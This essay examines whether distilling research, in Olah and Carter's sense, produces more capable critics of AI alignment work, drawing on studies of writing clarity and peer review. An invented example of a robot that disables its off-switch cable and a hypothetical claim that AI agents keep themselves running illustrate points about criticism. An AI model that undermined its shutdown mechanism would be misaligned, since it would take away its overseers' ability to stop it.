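# Research debt, distillation and the criticism of AI alignment research

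## What research debt, distillation and capable criticism mean

Research debt is the accumulated effort that readers must spend because researchers left their ideas badly explained, half worked out, awkwardly notated or buried among other work. Distillation reduces that effort by reworking existing research so that other people can follow it more easily. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at the research group Google Brain, set out both terms in an essay, *Research Debt* (2017). People working on AI safety adopted the terms, and some concluded from them that nobody can properly criticise alignment research until somebody has explained it. Whether better explanations produce more people who can find real faults is an empirical question, and answering it requires distinguishing between several meanings of "understanding".

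### Alignment research and where it appears

Alignment research aims to build AI systems that "behave in line with human intentions and values", according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023). It includes experiments on how language models respond to training, attempts to work out what goes on inside a neural network, and pure mathematics about how an ideal agent would form beliefs.

Much of this work never passes through a journal. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected what they could find up to the middle of 2022. They counted 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum (a curated community website), 707 preprints (manuscripts that authors put online themselves) and 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites. The true ratio of forum posts to preprints is probably lower than the three to one in these counts. The team suspected that it had missed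 recent preprints, trained a classifier to look for more, and found that preprints had been multiplying as fast as forum posts. Work on foundations, values and governance tended to go to the forum, and applied work to the preprint server. The large machine-learning conferences, which do use referees, have accepted many more safety papers since then.

AI companies also publish early work on their own blogs. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, invites ideas that are "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* publishes research notes that the team does not think warrant full publication, along with summaries of larger papers.

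Pieces like these often appear without formal peer review, in which an editor asks independent experts to examine a manuscript before publication. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who are setting up the journal, call the field's peer review "particularly fragmented" and partly blame a lack of suitable reviewers for some kinds of work. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong forum post, a reader who had moved over from neuroscience argued that public comments do the referees' job better and without the wait. Work can therefore be criticized without referees, but nobody has the job of checking a given post. Criticism comes from whoever happens to read the post and can follow it, so the quality of the explanation might matter more here than in a field with full-time editors.

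### The essay and its four forms of debt

*Distill* (2017), a post by Carter and Olah on Google's research blog, announced a new online journal of the same name two days before the essay came out. Olah wrote most of the essay and Carter illustrated it.

Olah and Carter compare learning a subject to climbing a mountain. Each generation struggles up, adds a few stones to the summit and leaves a slightly longer climb for the next. Researchers tend to regard the climb as a rite of passage, but Olah and Carter consider most of it waste, because good tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make it easier and hardly anyone writes them. They call this waste research debt, after technical debt, the programmers' term for writing software in a way that is quick now and troublesome later. The comparison is a good one, but the problem is worse in research. A software team often has to live with its own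 shortcuts, whereas a researcher who publishes an unclear paper leaves nearly all the extra work to strangers and so has little reason to notice it.

The essay lists four forms of the debt. The plainest is poor exposition, where an important idea has been published without a good explanation. A well-known candidate in alignment is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in, which works badly if the set never included the truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that infra-Bayesianism offers ways to model the beliefs and decisions of an agent in that position. *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a second attempt to make the theory accessible, is about 12,000 words long. One reader replied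 that they had "repeatedly bounced off" presentations of the theory and asked whether there was a better approach than learning topology and measure theory first. Another thought people needed a one-page explanation.

A couple of commenters are too few to represent all readers, and those who followed the text easily had less reason to comment. Some of the effort also comes from the mathematics itself, and no explanation could remove it. Only the avoidable effort is research debt, and nobody can tell from a confused comment how much of it there is. Still, the attitude that Olah and Carter complained of is easy enough to find. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, another introduction, describes engaging with Kosoy's work as "a rite of passage" in AI safety.

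Undigested ideas are those that the author has not finished thinking through, or has finished only in private. OpenAI's blog publishes some on purpose, including ideas that its researchers say they are still exploring. Olah and Carter would not object to that in itself, since they liken young ideas to early engineering prototypes and call a period of debt natural. It becomes a problem when the author moves on and the rough version remains the only public one. OpenAI says it posts early to get feedback, which assumes that at least some readers can criticise ideas in rough form.

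The third form is bad abstractions and notation. The essay's example from physics is the convention that an object with extra electrons is negative, which is awkward but which everyone now has to learn. A long-running example in alignment is the division of the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between what developers want and the objective they train a system on, and inner alignment is the match between that objective and what the trained system goes on to pursue. Evan Hubinger, who had helped introduce the terms, reported in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) that he had seen "a lot of confusion" about how to define them, and drew a diagram showing which sub-problems, if solved, would solve which larger ones.

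A diagram helps if the wording is the problem, but Alex Turner objects to the ideas themselves. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises his objection to the strategy of capturing what we want in a loss function (the score that training pushes down), training on it, and getting the AI to care only about optimising it. He argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, explaining the standard picture more clearly would not remove the research debt. Researchers would have to abandon the picture itself, which makes repairing the abstraction nearly the same activity as criticising the research programme.

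Even the field's name has this problem. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* distinguishes "aimability", getting a system to do what its maker intends whether or not that is good, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. It criticizes people for merging the two. The survey's phrase "intentions and values" covers both.

Noise, the last form of research debt, is the quantity of work that competes for attention with no easy way to filter it. Olah and Carter think experts meet research debt mainly in this form. In his announcement of the journal, excerpted in *A new machine learning journal* (2017), Olah wrote that a field in debt becomes "noisy and energy draining to follow". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual guide, shows the scale of the problem in alignment. It organises some 800 links, with about two hours' work behind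 each entry, and its compilers concede that it is "still too long to read". Guides like this can also add noise if they list work that doesn't exist, because readers without inside knowledge may spend hours looking for it. A commenter whose own group featured in one entry reported that the three titles listed there looked as if a language model had invented them, and that a critique listed beside them did not seem to exist.

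### Interpretive labour and distillation

In all four forms, the explainer has left work undone. Interpretive labour is the effort needed to get an idea from one mind to another, and the explainer and the audience share it. (For the term, Olah and Carter cite the anthropologist David Graeber and a 2015 post by Elizabeth Van Nostrand.) An explainer can work hard enough that the audience hardly notices the idea was difficult, or can do the minimum and leave the audience to struggle.

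How the explainer and reader split the work matters more as the audience grows, because the explainer does their share once but every reader has to do theirs. According to the essay, Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so an edit that saved each of them one second would save about 28 hours in all. The essay also gives a formula for the same trade-off in a group whose members all try to understand one another. Past a certain size, there is too much to read, so people retreat into narrower specialities and the field fragments.

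Distillation is the remedy that Olah and Carter propose, and they have a demanding idea of it. To explain something well often means transforming it, with new analogies, notation or pictures, and this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They conclude that a field cannot leave the job to non-experts, or to one person with a textbook contract. A distiller, then, is a person who explains other people's research, either independently or attached to a particular researcher or team. (Machine-learning engineers also use "distillation" for training a small model to imitate a large one, which has nothing to do with this.)

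The essay argues from experience and from examples, many of them mathematical, and reports no measurements. It also promises less than later uses of it might suggest. Olah and Carter expect distillation to help people understand ideas, think clearly and build on each other's work, but they say almost nothing about catching mistakes. The closest they come is a side remark that a researcher whose results are dull or irreproducible has a motive to obscure the fact, though they add that in their experience most good researchers are not much moved by such incentives. They also write that if we cannot explain an idea well, we often do not understand it as well as we could. A distiller who gets stuck might therefore have found a flaw in the idea or just reached the limit of their own knowledge, and it takes a further skill to tell which.

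### Capable critics and five levels of outcome

A capable critic is someone who can state a claim as its author would accept it, find a real fault in it or confirm that there is none, and defend that finding to the author. The first condition excludes people who refute a position that nobody holds. The third excludes lucky guesses and objections that fail at the author's first reply. Under the second, a reader who checks a correct proof line by line and finds nothing wrong has done a critic's job. That reader looks the same as one who agreed without checking, so a tester needs texts whose faults are known in advance to tell them apart.

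Nobody is a capable critic of all work. The commenter who caught the false titles in the shallow review was well placed to catch errors in one entry, and perhaps in no other. MacKinlay and Riedel describe a shortage of capable critics from an editor's perspective when they write that some kinds of alignment work lack appropriate reviewers.

An explanation can succeed in several ways short of producing such a person, and it helps to put the possible outcomes on a scale.

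| Level | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | People open the explanation | View counts, downloads |
| Comprehension | Readers can restate the claim and the reasons for it | Test questions, summaries that the author accepts |
| Fault-finding | Readers identify real errors, or correctly clear sound work | Experiments with known errors, notes sent to the author |
| Published criticism | A reader puts an objection where others can see it | Public comments, replies, rebuttal papers |
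| A changed claim | The author corrects, narrows or withdraws the claim | Errata, revised versions, retractions |

An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose a researcher posts fifty pages of mathematics to support the claim that a robot will leave its off-switch in working order if it earns the same score whether or not its operators switch it off. Such a robot loses nothing by being switched off, so it has no reason to prevent it. A distiller turns the fifty pages into three, with a good diagram, and 20,000 people open the result. The distillation has reach, but most of those people may have left after the first paragraph.

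Suppose that 300 readers take a quiz, and 240 of them restate the claim and its reasoning correctly. Those 240 have understood the argument, but they may all believe something false. Say the robot earns 10 points for drilling a hole in a wall, and the off-switch's cable runs behind the spot where it has to drill. Working around the cable would take extra time and reduce the score to 9.9, so the robot cuts it. Equal reward has removed the robot's motive to sabotage the switch, but it has also left the robot with no motive to protect it. The quiz could not reveal this fault because it only asked about the argument as written, which left out this case.

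Five readers think of the cable, but only one posts a comment. The other four mention it to a friend or assume that someone so good at mathematics must have dealt with it already. Another reader, who thinks the post was about robots in general, publishes a long rebuttal of the view that no robot would ever resist being switched off. A tally of published criticism would give the two objections equal weight, although the second comes from a reader who misunderstood the post.

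The author may ignore both comments, or may accept the one about the cable and now claim only that the robot has no motive to disable the switch in order to stay on. The second outcome matters most, but even it would not show that the three-page version had helped, since a colleague with the original fifty pages might have thought of the cable too. One would have to find out which version the commenter had read, and whether they could have made the same comment after reading the other.

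## The argument that unexplained work escapes criticism

The case for expecting distillation to produce critics is a short chain of reasoning:

1. Nobody can find a fault in a piece of work, or confirm that it has none, without understanding it.
2. Understanding takes effort, and a bad explanation adds to the effort.
3. People who doubt a research programme have the least reason to make that effort, since they expect to get little from it.
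4. The people who read badly explained work closely are therefore few and mostly sympathetic.
5. A few sympathetic readers will publish little serious criticism, so better explanations should bring more of it.

Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* is about understanding research and building on it, and does not make this argument. Its case extends naturally to criticism, which is one of the things people do with work they understand. But someone who hopes to use a result has a reason to struggle through a badly explained paper, while a sceptic can ignore it.

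### Hours spent explaining and hours spent reading

Olah and Carter's formula covers a group of N researchers who all want to understand one another. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, so each person's total is about *a* + *b*N hours. (Strictly there are N − 1 colleagues, which hardly matters in a large group.)

Now suppose everyone spends *c* extra hours on explaining, and this saves a reader *s* hours on each explanation. A person's total changes by *c* − *s*N, so the extra work saves time overall whenever *c* is less than *s*N. The same condition holds for a single author with N readers, if we add up everybody's hours. If 50 extra hours of writing save each reader 5 hours, the time saved equals the time spent at 10 readers. With 100 readers, the extra writing saves 450 hours overall.

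The author, however, spends the 50 hours and gets none of the savings. Even in a group whose members all read each other's work, each member benefits from the others' clarity but not their own, so each would save the most time by explaining badly while the others explain well. This fits Olah and Carter's view that researchers neglect distillation mainly because it is not worth their while to take energy away from getting results.

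Better explanations could let a field grow larger before its researchers have too much to read, as some invented figures illustrate. If researchers have 200 hours a year, spend 20 of them explaining their own work and need 6 to understand each colleague's, they can keep up with 30 people. If they spend 60 hours explaining and the reading time falls to 2 hours per colleague, they can keep up with 70. People outside that circle are unlikely to criticise their work, but the model doesn't address critics more directly than this.

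### From hours saved to critics gained

The *a* + *b*N model assumes that all N people will read the work however much effort it takes. The argument about criticism concerns the people who give up, so it needs a different calculation.

In an invented case, a research programme has 200 possible critics, each with a limit on the hours they would spend to understand it. The original papers take 40 hours to understand, and a distiller could bring this down to 15.

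| Most hours they would spend | People | Read it at 40 hours | Read it at 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 100 |

The distillation raises the number of people who understand the work from 40 to 100. If 30% of each group have the skills to find a fault, the number who could find one rises only from 12 to 30. If none of them has any reason to publish what they find, published criticism stays at zero.

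Skill at finding faults may not be spread so evenly. If half of the 40 most committed readers have it but only a tenth of the next 60 do, the number of readers who can find faults rises from 20 to 26. But if a tenth of the committed readers doubt the programme and half of the next 60 do, the number of doubters who understand the work rises from 4 to 34, a much larger proportional increase than the rise in total readers from 40 to 100. The claim about sympathetic readers depends on people who give up being more likely to doubt the programme than people who persist.

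A partial improvement can look excellent in the *a* + *b*N model and still produce no critics. If the distiller only cuts the 40 hours to 25, the committed readers save 600 hours in total, but nobody new reads the work.

### What a critic needs besides a clear text

Some faults in a paper take much less understanding to find than others. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that machine-learning conferences open a track for refutations, lists several disputes over prominent papers. In one, a prize-winning paper claimed that a way of condensing training data also protected privacy. Its critics ran statistical tests and found that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, which somebody could discover without following the paper's theory. They had to read the proof closely, however, to show that it assumed something stronger than the result it was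 meant to establish.

In another dispute, Francesco Orabona, who co-wrote *Position*, claimed that the core contribution of a different prize-winning paper was already eight years old. Someone explaining the new paper could have pointed this out only if they knew the older literature. Work may therefore escape criticism because readers lack the skill to assess it, as well as because it is poorly explained. Conferences are already short of skilled reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues report that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as less than a decade earlier, and that the number of qualified reviewers has grown far more slowly.

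The two causes overlap. A reader who lacks the mathematics can spend hours learning it, and a good distillation can shorten that time by teaching only the parts the argument uses. It is less clear how a distillation could teach someone to notice that a conclusion depends entirely on one assumption.

A reader can also understand every step of an argument, be sure that the conclusion is false and still not find the fault. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave Zeno's paradox as an example in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Zeno argued in about three steps that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that he was wrong, but by Garfinkel's account nobody could say clearly why until around 1900, when mathematicians had the concepts to describe motion precisely. He thinks arguments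 about AI that use ideas such as "intelligence", "goals" and "optimisation power" may have faults that are hard to find for the same reason, and the conclusions of those arguments are less obviously false. Such a reader needs a better concept. Olah and Carter would count creating one as distillation, but few people who set out to summarise a paper will manage it.

### Arguments that nobody wrote down

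Garfinkel mainly discussed the argument that advanced AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. He said much of this argument existed only in people's heads, in conversation or in private Google documents. One version depends on a sudden jump from fairly limited systems to one that can do everything a person can. Some people argue for such a jump by analogy with human evolution, but in 2020 Garfinkel knew of no piece of writing longer than a page that made the analogy properly.

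A reader who notices a gap in the public version of an argument may assume that experts have filled it in a document the reader cannot see, and so say nothing. Others conclude from the lack of objections that somebody has vetted the argument. Howie Lempel, the interviewer, compared this to an information cascade, in which people take one another's acceptance as evidence. He added that nobody can know whether they have caught up on a literature like this, which discourages people from speaking.

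Distillation would help here if the distiller could get the missing material. An adjunct distiller could ask the researchers for it, but an independent one can explain only what is already public. Garfinkel wanted researchers to write down their own reasons, partly because an argument that seems sound in conversation often turns out to have a gap once its author writes it down. Publication would also let them hear from people they would never have talked to.

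Leaving an argument unexplained can protect it from criticism, but it can also make readers less likely to believe it. Garfinkel gave little weight to the case for a sudden jump because he had never seen it in detail. Some people told him that this was unfair, and they may have been right.

### Sympathetic readers and sceptics

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* counts against the claim that clear explanation attracts criticism. It set out the classic arguments at length and was widely read, yet Garfinkel recalled few detailed critiques made in good faith. He named Robin Hanson, Katja Grace and Brian Tomasik as having written substantial criticisms of these or similar arguments, and found it rather mysterious that they had not had more influence. Criticism also seems to need explaining and publicising.

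The book's clarity did help Garfinkel, who could take its premises one at a time because Bostrom had written them out. But Garfinkel was also a sympathetic reader, whom the book had convinced and drawn into the subject. After working through it, he thought an existential accident perhaps a tenth as likely as he had before. So a sympathetic reader can be a capable critic, and may have more patience for the job than a sceptic. This weakens the inference that a mostly sympathetic readership will be mostly uncritical.

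Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, gives a reason to keep part of that step. He argues that readers of intellectual gurus often judge profound what they have failed to grasp, and that in a whole population this can turn into runaway overappreciation. If so, obscure writing would drive off sceptics and raise the author's standing among those who stayed. Sperber offers this as an explanation and applies it to gurus, whose readers already trust them. Most authors get no such benefit, and readers count their obscurity as a flaw. Clear writing might also lead readers to agree without good reason, a possibility psychologists have tested with simplified science texts.

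Sceptics sometimes have a strong reason to read a famous result closely, since refuting it can make their reputation. In the disputes above, critics challenged two prize-winning papers. The claim that doubters will not make the effort to understand a research programme is probably most accurate for obscure work, where hardly anyone would care about a refutation.

### Faults that nobody gains by publishing

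A lack of reward for criticism would explain its absence just as well as a lack of understanding. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who discovered that the inventors of a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. The researcher had understood the work, but posted the finding on Twitter and left it there, saying that the field would not value a paper about it.

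Another of their cases comes from work on training language models with human feedback, which is close to alignment. Researchers at OpenAI published an equation for how far answers move from the original model's when several are generated and only the best is kept. Others relied on it to study the effects of optimizing too hard for an imperfect score. Papers from 2024 and 2025 showed that the equation gives only a loose upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether this changes the original results. Anyone who did might find that nothing important changes, which would be useful to know but would make a dull paper.

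Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on anecdotes and personal experience, and several of them took part in the disputes they list. Their cases show that some critics keep quiet because they would not be rewarded for speaking up, but not how many do.

Published criticism is rare in established sciences too. In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) found that only 207 of 330 leading journals in 22 disciplines accepted critiques of published papers. They then sampled 2,066 articles that those journals had published in 2018. Only 39 (1.9%) had a web page that mentioned a critique. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques the team found, and in 41 of those replies they asserted that their conclusions were unchanged.

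Those figures leave out criticism that journals did not link to, including anything on blogs. Even so, a low rate of published criticism in alignment would not by itself be evidence of bad explanations, since fields with editors and referees have low rates too. Journals' rules probably explain some of the low rates. Half of the time limits that Hardwicke and colleagues found in journal policies were 12 weeks or shorter, and one was two weeks. A reader who has to find 40 spare hours could easily miss the deadline. But clinical medicine, which had the strictest limits of any discipline, typically 400 words and four weeks, also published the most critiques. All 15 of its journals accepted them, compared with 2 of the 15 in mathematics. Whether a field expects criticism may matter more than how many words and weeks it allows critics.

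NeurIPS is now experimenting with a reward for checking other people's work. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces that the 2026 conference will include the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an existing venue for studies that repeat earlier work, as an official track. The organisers welcome confirmations as well as failures to reproduce, so someone who checks a paper and finds nothing wrong can get credit for it. Authors must first have their study accepted by the journal TMLR. They must also choose a paper published in a top machine-learning conference or journal since 2025, which excludes work that exists only as a forum post.

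Schaeffer and colleagues want something broader. They avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can be perfectly reproducible while its interpretation is misleading. Their example is the prediction that AI models will degrade quickly as they train on text and images made by earlier models. This follows if each model trains only on the previous model's output, but researchers who mixed real data with the synthetic data found little or no degradation. Many faults in alignment arguments are probably of this kind, with valid reasoning from a faulty assumption.

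### Claims too vague to be wrong

Some claims might escape criticism no matter how well they are explained. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino argue in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* that incentives favour ambiguous theories, because scientists can use the ambiguity, deliberately or not, to make the support for a claim look stronger than it is. Scientists may read the claim broadly to cover evidence it was never about ("theory stretching"), or narrowly after seeing the results, so that it seems to have predicted them exactly ("post-hoc precision").

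Suppose a researcher claims that capable AI agents tend to keep themselves running. If an agent saves a backup of its work, the researcher counts this as support, although the agent may only have been protecting the work. If every agent in an experiment shuts down when asked except the one with the longest task, the researcher says the claim was only ever about agents with long tasks. When a critic attacks either the broad or the narrow version of the claim, the researcher will say it meant the other.

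A distiller could rewrite an ambiguous claim about agents in prose that more people understand without making the claim any easier to test. A good distiller would ask the author which agents the claim covers and what behaviour would count against it. The answers would give critics a specific claim to test. If the author could not answer, the distiller would already have found a fault.

### When the explainer finds the error

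Some alignment researchers have objected to treating distillation as a separate activity. Original researchers also read, get confused and gradually become less confused, though they may not write up how it happened. Someone preparing an explanation may notice a mistake in the source, which is original research. The distinction looks clearest in mathematics, where one person proves a theorem and another can explain it. It is less clear in conceptual alignment work, where people argue across blogs, papers and talks, and restating a claim is often part of the argument.

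The objection is largely right, and it adds a second way for distillation to produce criticism. In the numbered argument, criticism comes from a distillation's readers, some of whom become critics. But the explainer can also be the critic and find an error while writing, even if nobody reads the distillation. This produces only one or a few critics per explanation, and they have usually spent more time on the work than any reader would. If people who make that sort of effort are mostly sympathetic to the work, distillers will be too.

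A sympathetic distiller may also repair an argument without noticing. Garfinkel compared the classic arguments about AI risk to a mathematical proof with missing steps, which the author may have had clearly in mind but Garfinkel could not fill in. A distiller who finds such a gap can report it or supply a plausible step. If the distiller supplies the step, the public explanation is sounder than the original, and its readers cannot tell that anything was missing.

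### Criticising a summary

Readers of a summary may end up criticising only the summary. According to Garfinkel, many of Bostrom's critics asked why a machine clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would do something so stupid. Bostrom had addressed this in his book with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can pursue almost any goal intelligently, including a bizarre one, but the paperclip example had spread further than the reasoning behind it. Garfinkel thought the objection deserved little weight as an argument, but he took it as some evidence that something was wrong, especially because people who knew machine learning seemed somewhat more likely to react that way.

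The opposite mistake is harder to notice because it produces no objection for the author to answer. If a distiller leaves out a faulty step because it is technical or dull, a careful reader can check everything in the summary, find no errors and wrongly conclude that the original work is sound.

A capable critic can avoid both mistakes by checking the steps that matter against the original, but this takes time. For the 200 possible critics, the distillation took 15 hours to understand. If checking the crucial step against the original papers takes another 10, the total is 25 hours, and the 60 people who would spend no more than 20 drop out again. They have formed an opinion of the work from the distillation, but they cannot defend it to the author. If the distiller notes beside each claim exactly where it appears in the original and what the summary leaves out, the check might take 3 hours,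 and all 60 could finish it.

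## Experiments on how clear writing changes readers' judgement

Psychologists and economists have run experiments in which some people read a clear version of a text and others read a harder version. Most measured whether readers liked the text, believed it or felt they understood it. In other experiments, mostly in medicine, researchers counted how many known errors expert reviewers found in a paper. Nobody seems to have combined the two methods, which would directly test whether distillation produces critics.

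### Economists rate edited papers more highly

For *Writing Matters* (2023), Feld, Lines and Ross collected 30 papers by 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors improved each paper, focusing on the title, abstract and introduction. One worked on the structure and the other on the sentences, and together they spent about six hours per paper. The editors did not know enough economics to change the technical content, and the students checked that the edited versions kept the original meaning.

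Thirty economists then rated ten papers each, five in the original version and five in the edited one. The economists all had PhDs and regularly judged other people's papers. None of them saw both versions of a paper or knew that editors had worked on any of the papers, and only six guessed that the project was about writing.

The economists rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher for overall quality on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. On average, they put their chance of accepting an original paper for a conference at 59%, and editing raised this by 8.4 percentage points. It also raised their estimate of the chance that a good journal would publish the paper, from 33% to 37%. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a finding that a paper is 3.7 percentage points more likely to get past the editors of the *Journal of Human Resources*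 if its author once worked with an editor of that journal.

The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, which is too short to check a statistical argument. Feld and colleagues consider their results most informative about quick decisions, such as choosing papers for a conference. The ratings don't belong on any of the five outcome levels, because nobody tested what the economists had understood or asked them to list faults. Feld and colleagues do cite some evidence for the comprehension level, from a 2021 experiment by Benjamin Freeling and others. Undergraduates in that experiment understood well-written scientific abstracts better than badly written ones, and were also more confident that they had understood them.

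Readers may be right to rate the same content higher when it is written more clearly. Good writing is part of what makes a paper good, and a clear introduction may reveal a contribution that a hurried reader would otherwise miss. But if clear writing made merits and faults equally visible, it should raise the ratings of sound papers and lower those of unsound ones. Feld and colleagues analysed well-written and badly written papers separately, but not sound and unsound ones, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

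### Armstrong's opposite result

In an older experiment, reported in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980), clearer writing lowered the ratings. The idea came from a hoax in which an actor, introduced as "Dr. Fox", gave a nonsensical lecture to 55 educated people, who found it clear and stimulating. Armstrong wondered whether obscure prose would impress academics in the same way.

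He took the concluding sections of four management papers and rewrote each to make it easier without changing its content. For two of them he also wrote a harder version. Thirty-two management professors and lecturers read one version of each passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were as follows:

| Subject of the passage | Easy version | Published original | Difficult version |
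|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping habits | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing by professional firms | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| Queues | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easy versions scored significantly lower than the others, and Armstrong concluded that academics are impressed by less readable articles, though he described the support as modest. The table is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. More than half of the total gap between the easy versions and the originals comes from the passage on queues. Where there was a difficult version, it should have scored highest if obscurity impresses people, but it scored slightly below the original. Every rewritten passage scored lower than the published one, so readers may have disliked something about Armstrong's rewriting other than how easy it was to read. The results also give little support to Sperber's suggestion that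 readers admire what they cannot follow, though Armstrong's readers did not know who had written the passages and so had no guru to admire.

Feld and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results partly to their larger sample, professional editors and use of whole papers. The size of the change may also matter. Both experiments used formulas that estimate, from the length of words and sentences, how many years of schooling a reader needs. Feld's editors lowered the introductions from 15.3 years to 14.7, while Armstrong lowered his passages from 14–17 years to 7–11. Armstrong's change was roughly ten times as large, though the formulas differ slightly, and his easy passages were much simpler than anything in the management journals. Experts may welcome writing that is clear by the standards of their field but distrust writing that seems meant for schoolchildren. If so, a distiller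 who simplifies for the general public could lose the readers best able to find faults.

### Jargon and lay readers

Lay readers seem to argue more with difficult texts. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) tested how jargon affected 650 people's views of emerging technologies. Jargon made the information harder to process, which made readers more resistant to persuasion. Hillary Shulman, a co-author, said in Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* that people who struggle with jargon start to argue back because they dislike what they are reading. People who find a text easy are easier to persuade and more likely to support the technology.

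This finding fits poorly with the argument that unexplained work escapes criticism, since the people who read the jargon resisted it more. But readers can resist a text without finding a fault in it, for example by rejecting a sound argument out of irritation. The experiment did not test whether the readers' objections were correct.

Another experiment with 650 people, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, found that jargon made a text harder to process even when the text defined the terms. Jargon also affected how far readers identified with the scientific community, which in turn affected their interest in science and their sense of having understood. Adding a glossary, which is about the easiest way to try to improve an explanation, may therefore achieve little. Greater interest might help an explanation reach more people, but a reader's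 sense of having understood can't replace a comprehension test.

### The easiness effect

The easiness effect is the tendency of people who read simplified science texts to agree more with the claims in them and to trust their own judgement more. Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues at the University of Münster reported it in *When science becomes too easy* (2017), after comparing how lay readers responded to articles written for the general public and articles written for experts. According to The Psychologist, people who read a popular article agreed more with its claim, were more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Scharrer's team suggested that simplified texts may give readers the impression of having "a fairly complete picture" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too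 easy*).

A reader with that impression has little reason to check a summary against the original. But agreeing more is a mistake only if the claim is false or the evidence for it is weak. Popular and expert articles can also differ in how much detail they give, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of clarity.

Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* criticised the study for having only 73 participants and a moderate effect, in a discipline where many findings have failed to replicate. Later results are mixed. In *Information easiness affects non-experts’ evaluation of scientific claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler tested an even smaller sample of 43 undergraduates, who firmly believed that humans are changing the climate, and reported that the easiness of the information affected their evaluations despite these beliefs.

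The University of Cologne describes a newer experiment that used video summaries of research. Viewers found the easier videos more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate the studies themselves. Warning them about the effect beforehand did not remove it. Kai Kaspar, who led the work, considers the effect very robust. However, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports that avoiding jargon does not necessarily make readers overestimate their own judgement. Removing jargon is only one way to make a text easier, which might explain some of the disagreement.

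### How many planted errors reviewers find

A planted-error test measures fault-finding directly, because the researchers know which faults are in the text. A 1998 trial gave 420 reviewers a paper with eight added weaknesses to study whether hiding authors' names or requiring signed reports improved peer review. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) used the method to study reviewer training at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published papers about ways of organising clinical work.

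Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that about 600 reviewers found an average of only 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Those who went on to the later papers found 2.71 and 3.0. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

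These counts may understate what the reviewers could do. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper, and people may make less effort when they know a review is a test. But other reviewers discovered that the papers were altered versions of published articles, and some of those reviewers looked harder for errors as a result. Schroter and colleagues describe the papers as straightforward accounts of trials, so the reviewers presumably understood most of what they read, yet they still missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

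After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a day of training and another received materials to study at home. A third group had no training. The average number of major errors that each group found afterwards was:

| Group | Second paper, two to three months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Studied at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Attended a training day | 2.96 | 3.18 |
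| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper. In the third, the trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, but the untrained group improved more, perhaps through practice. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' starting scores and for multiple tests. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors.

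Training had a longer-lasting effect on the reviewers' verdicts. Of those who studied at home, 91% recommended rejecting the third paper, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right verdict on papers this bad, but the test included no sound papers, so the higher rate could reflect either better judgement or a greater willingness to reject.

### Why readers can understand more and find no more faults

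To find a fault, a reader has to understand the argument, decide to check it and notice what is wrong. Clear writing could help readers understand an argument but make them less inclined to check it.

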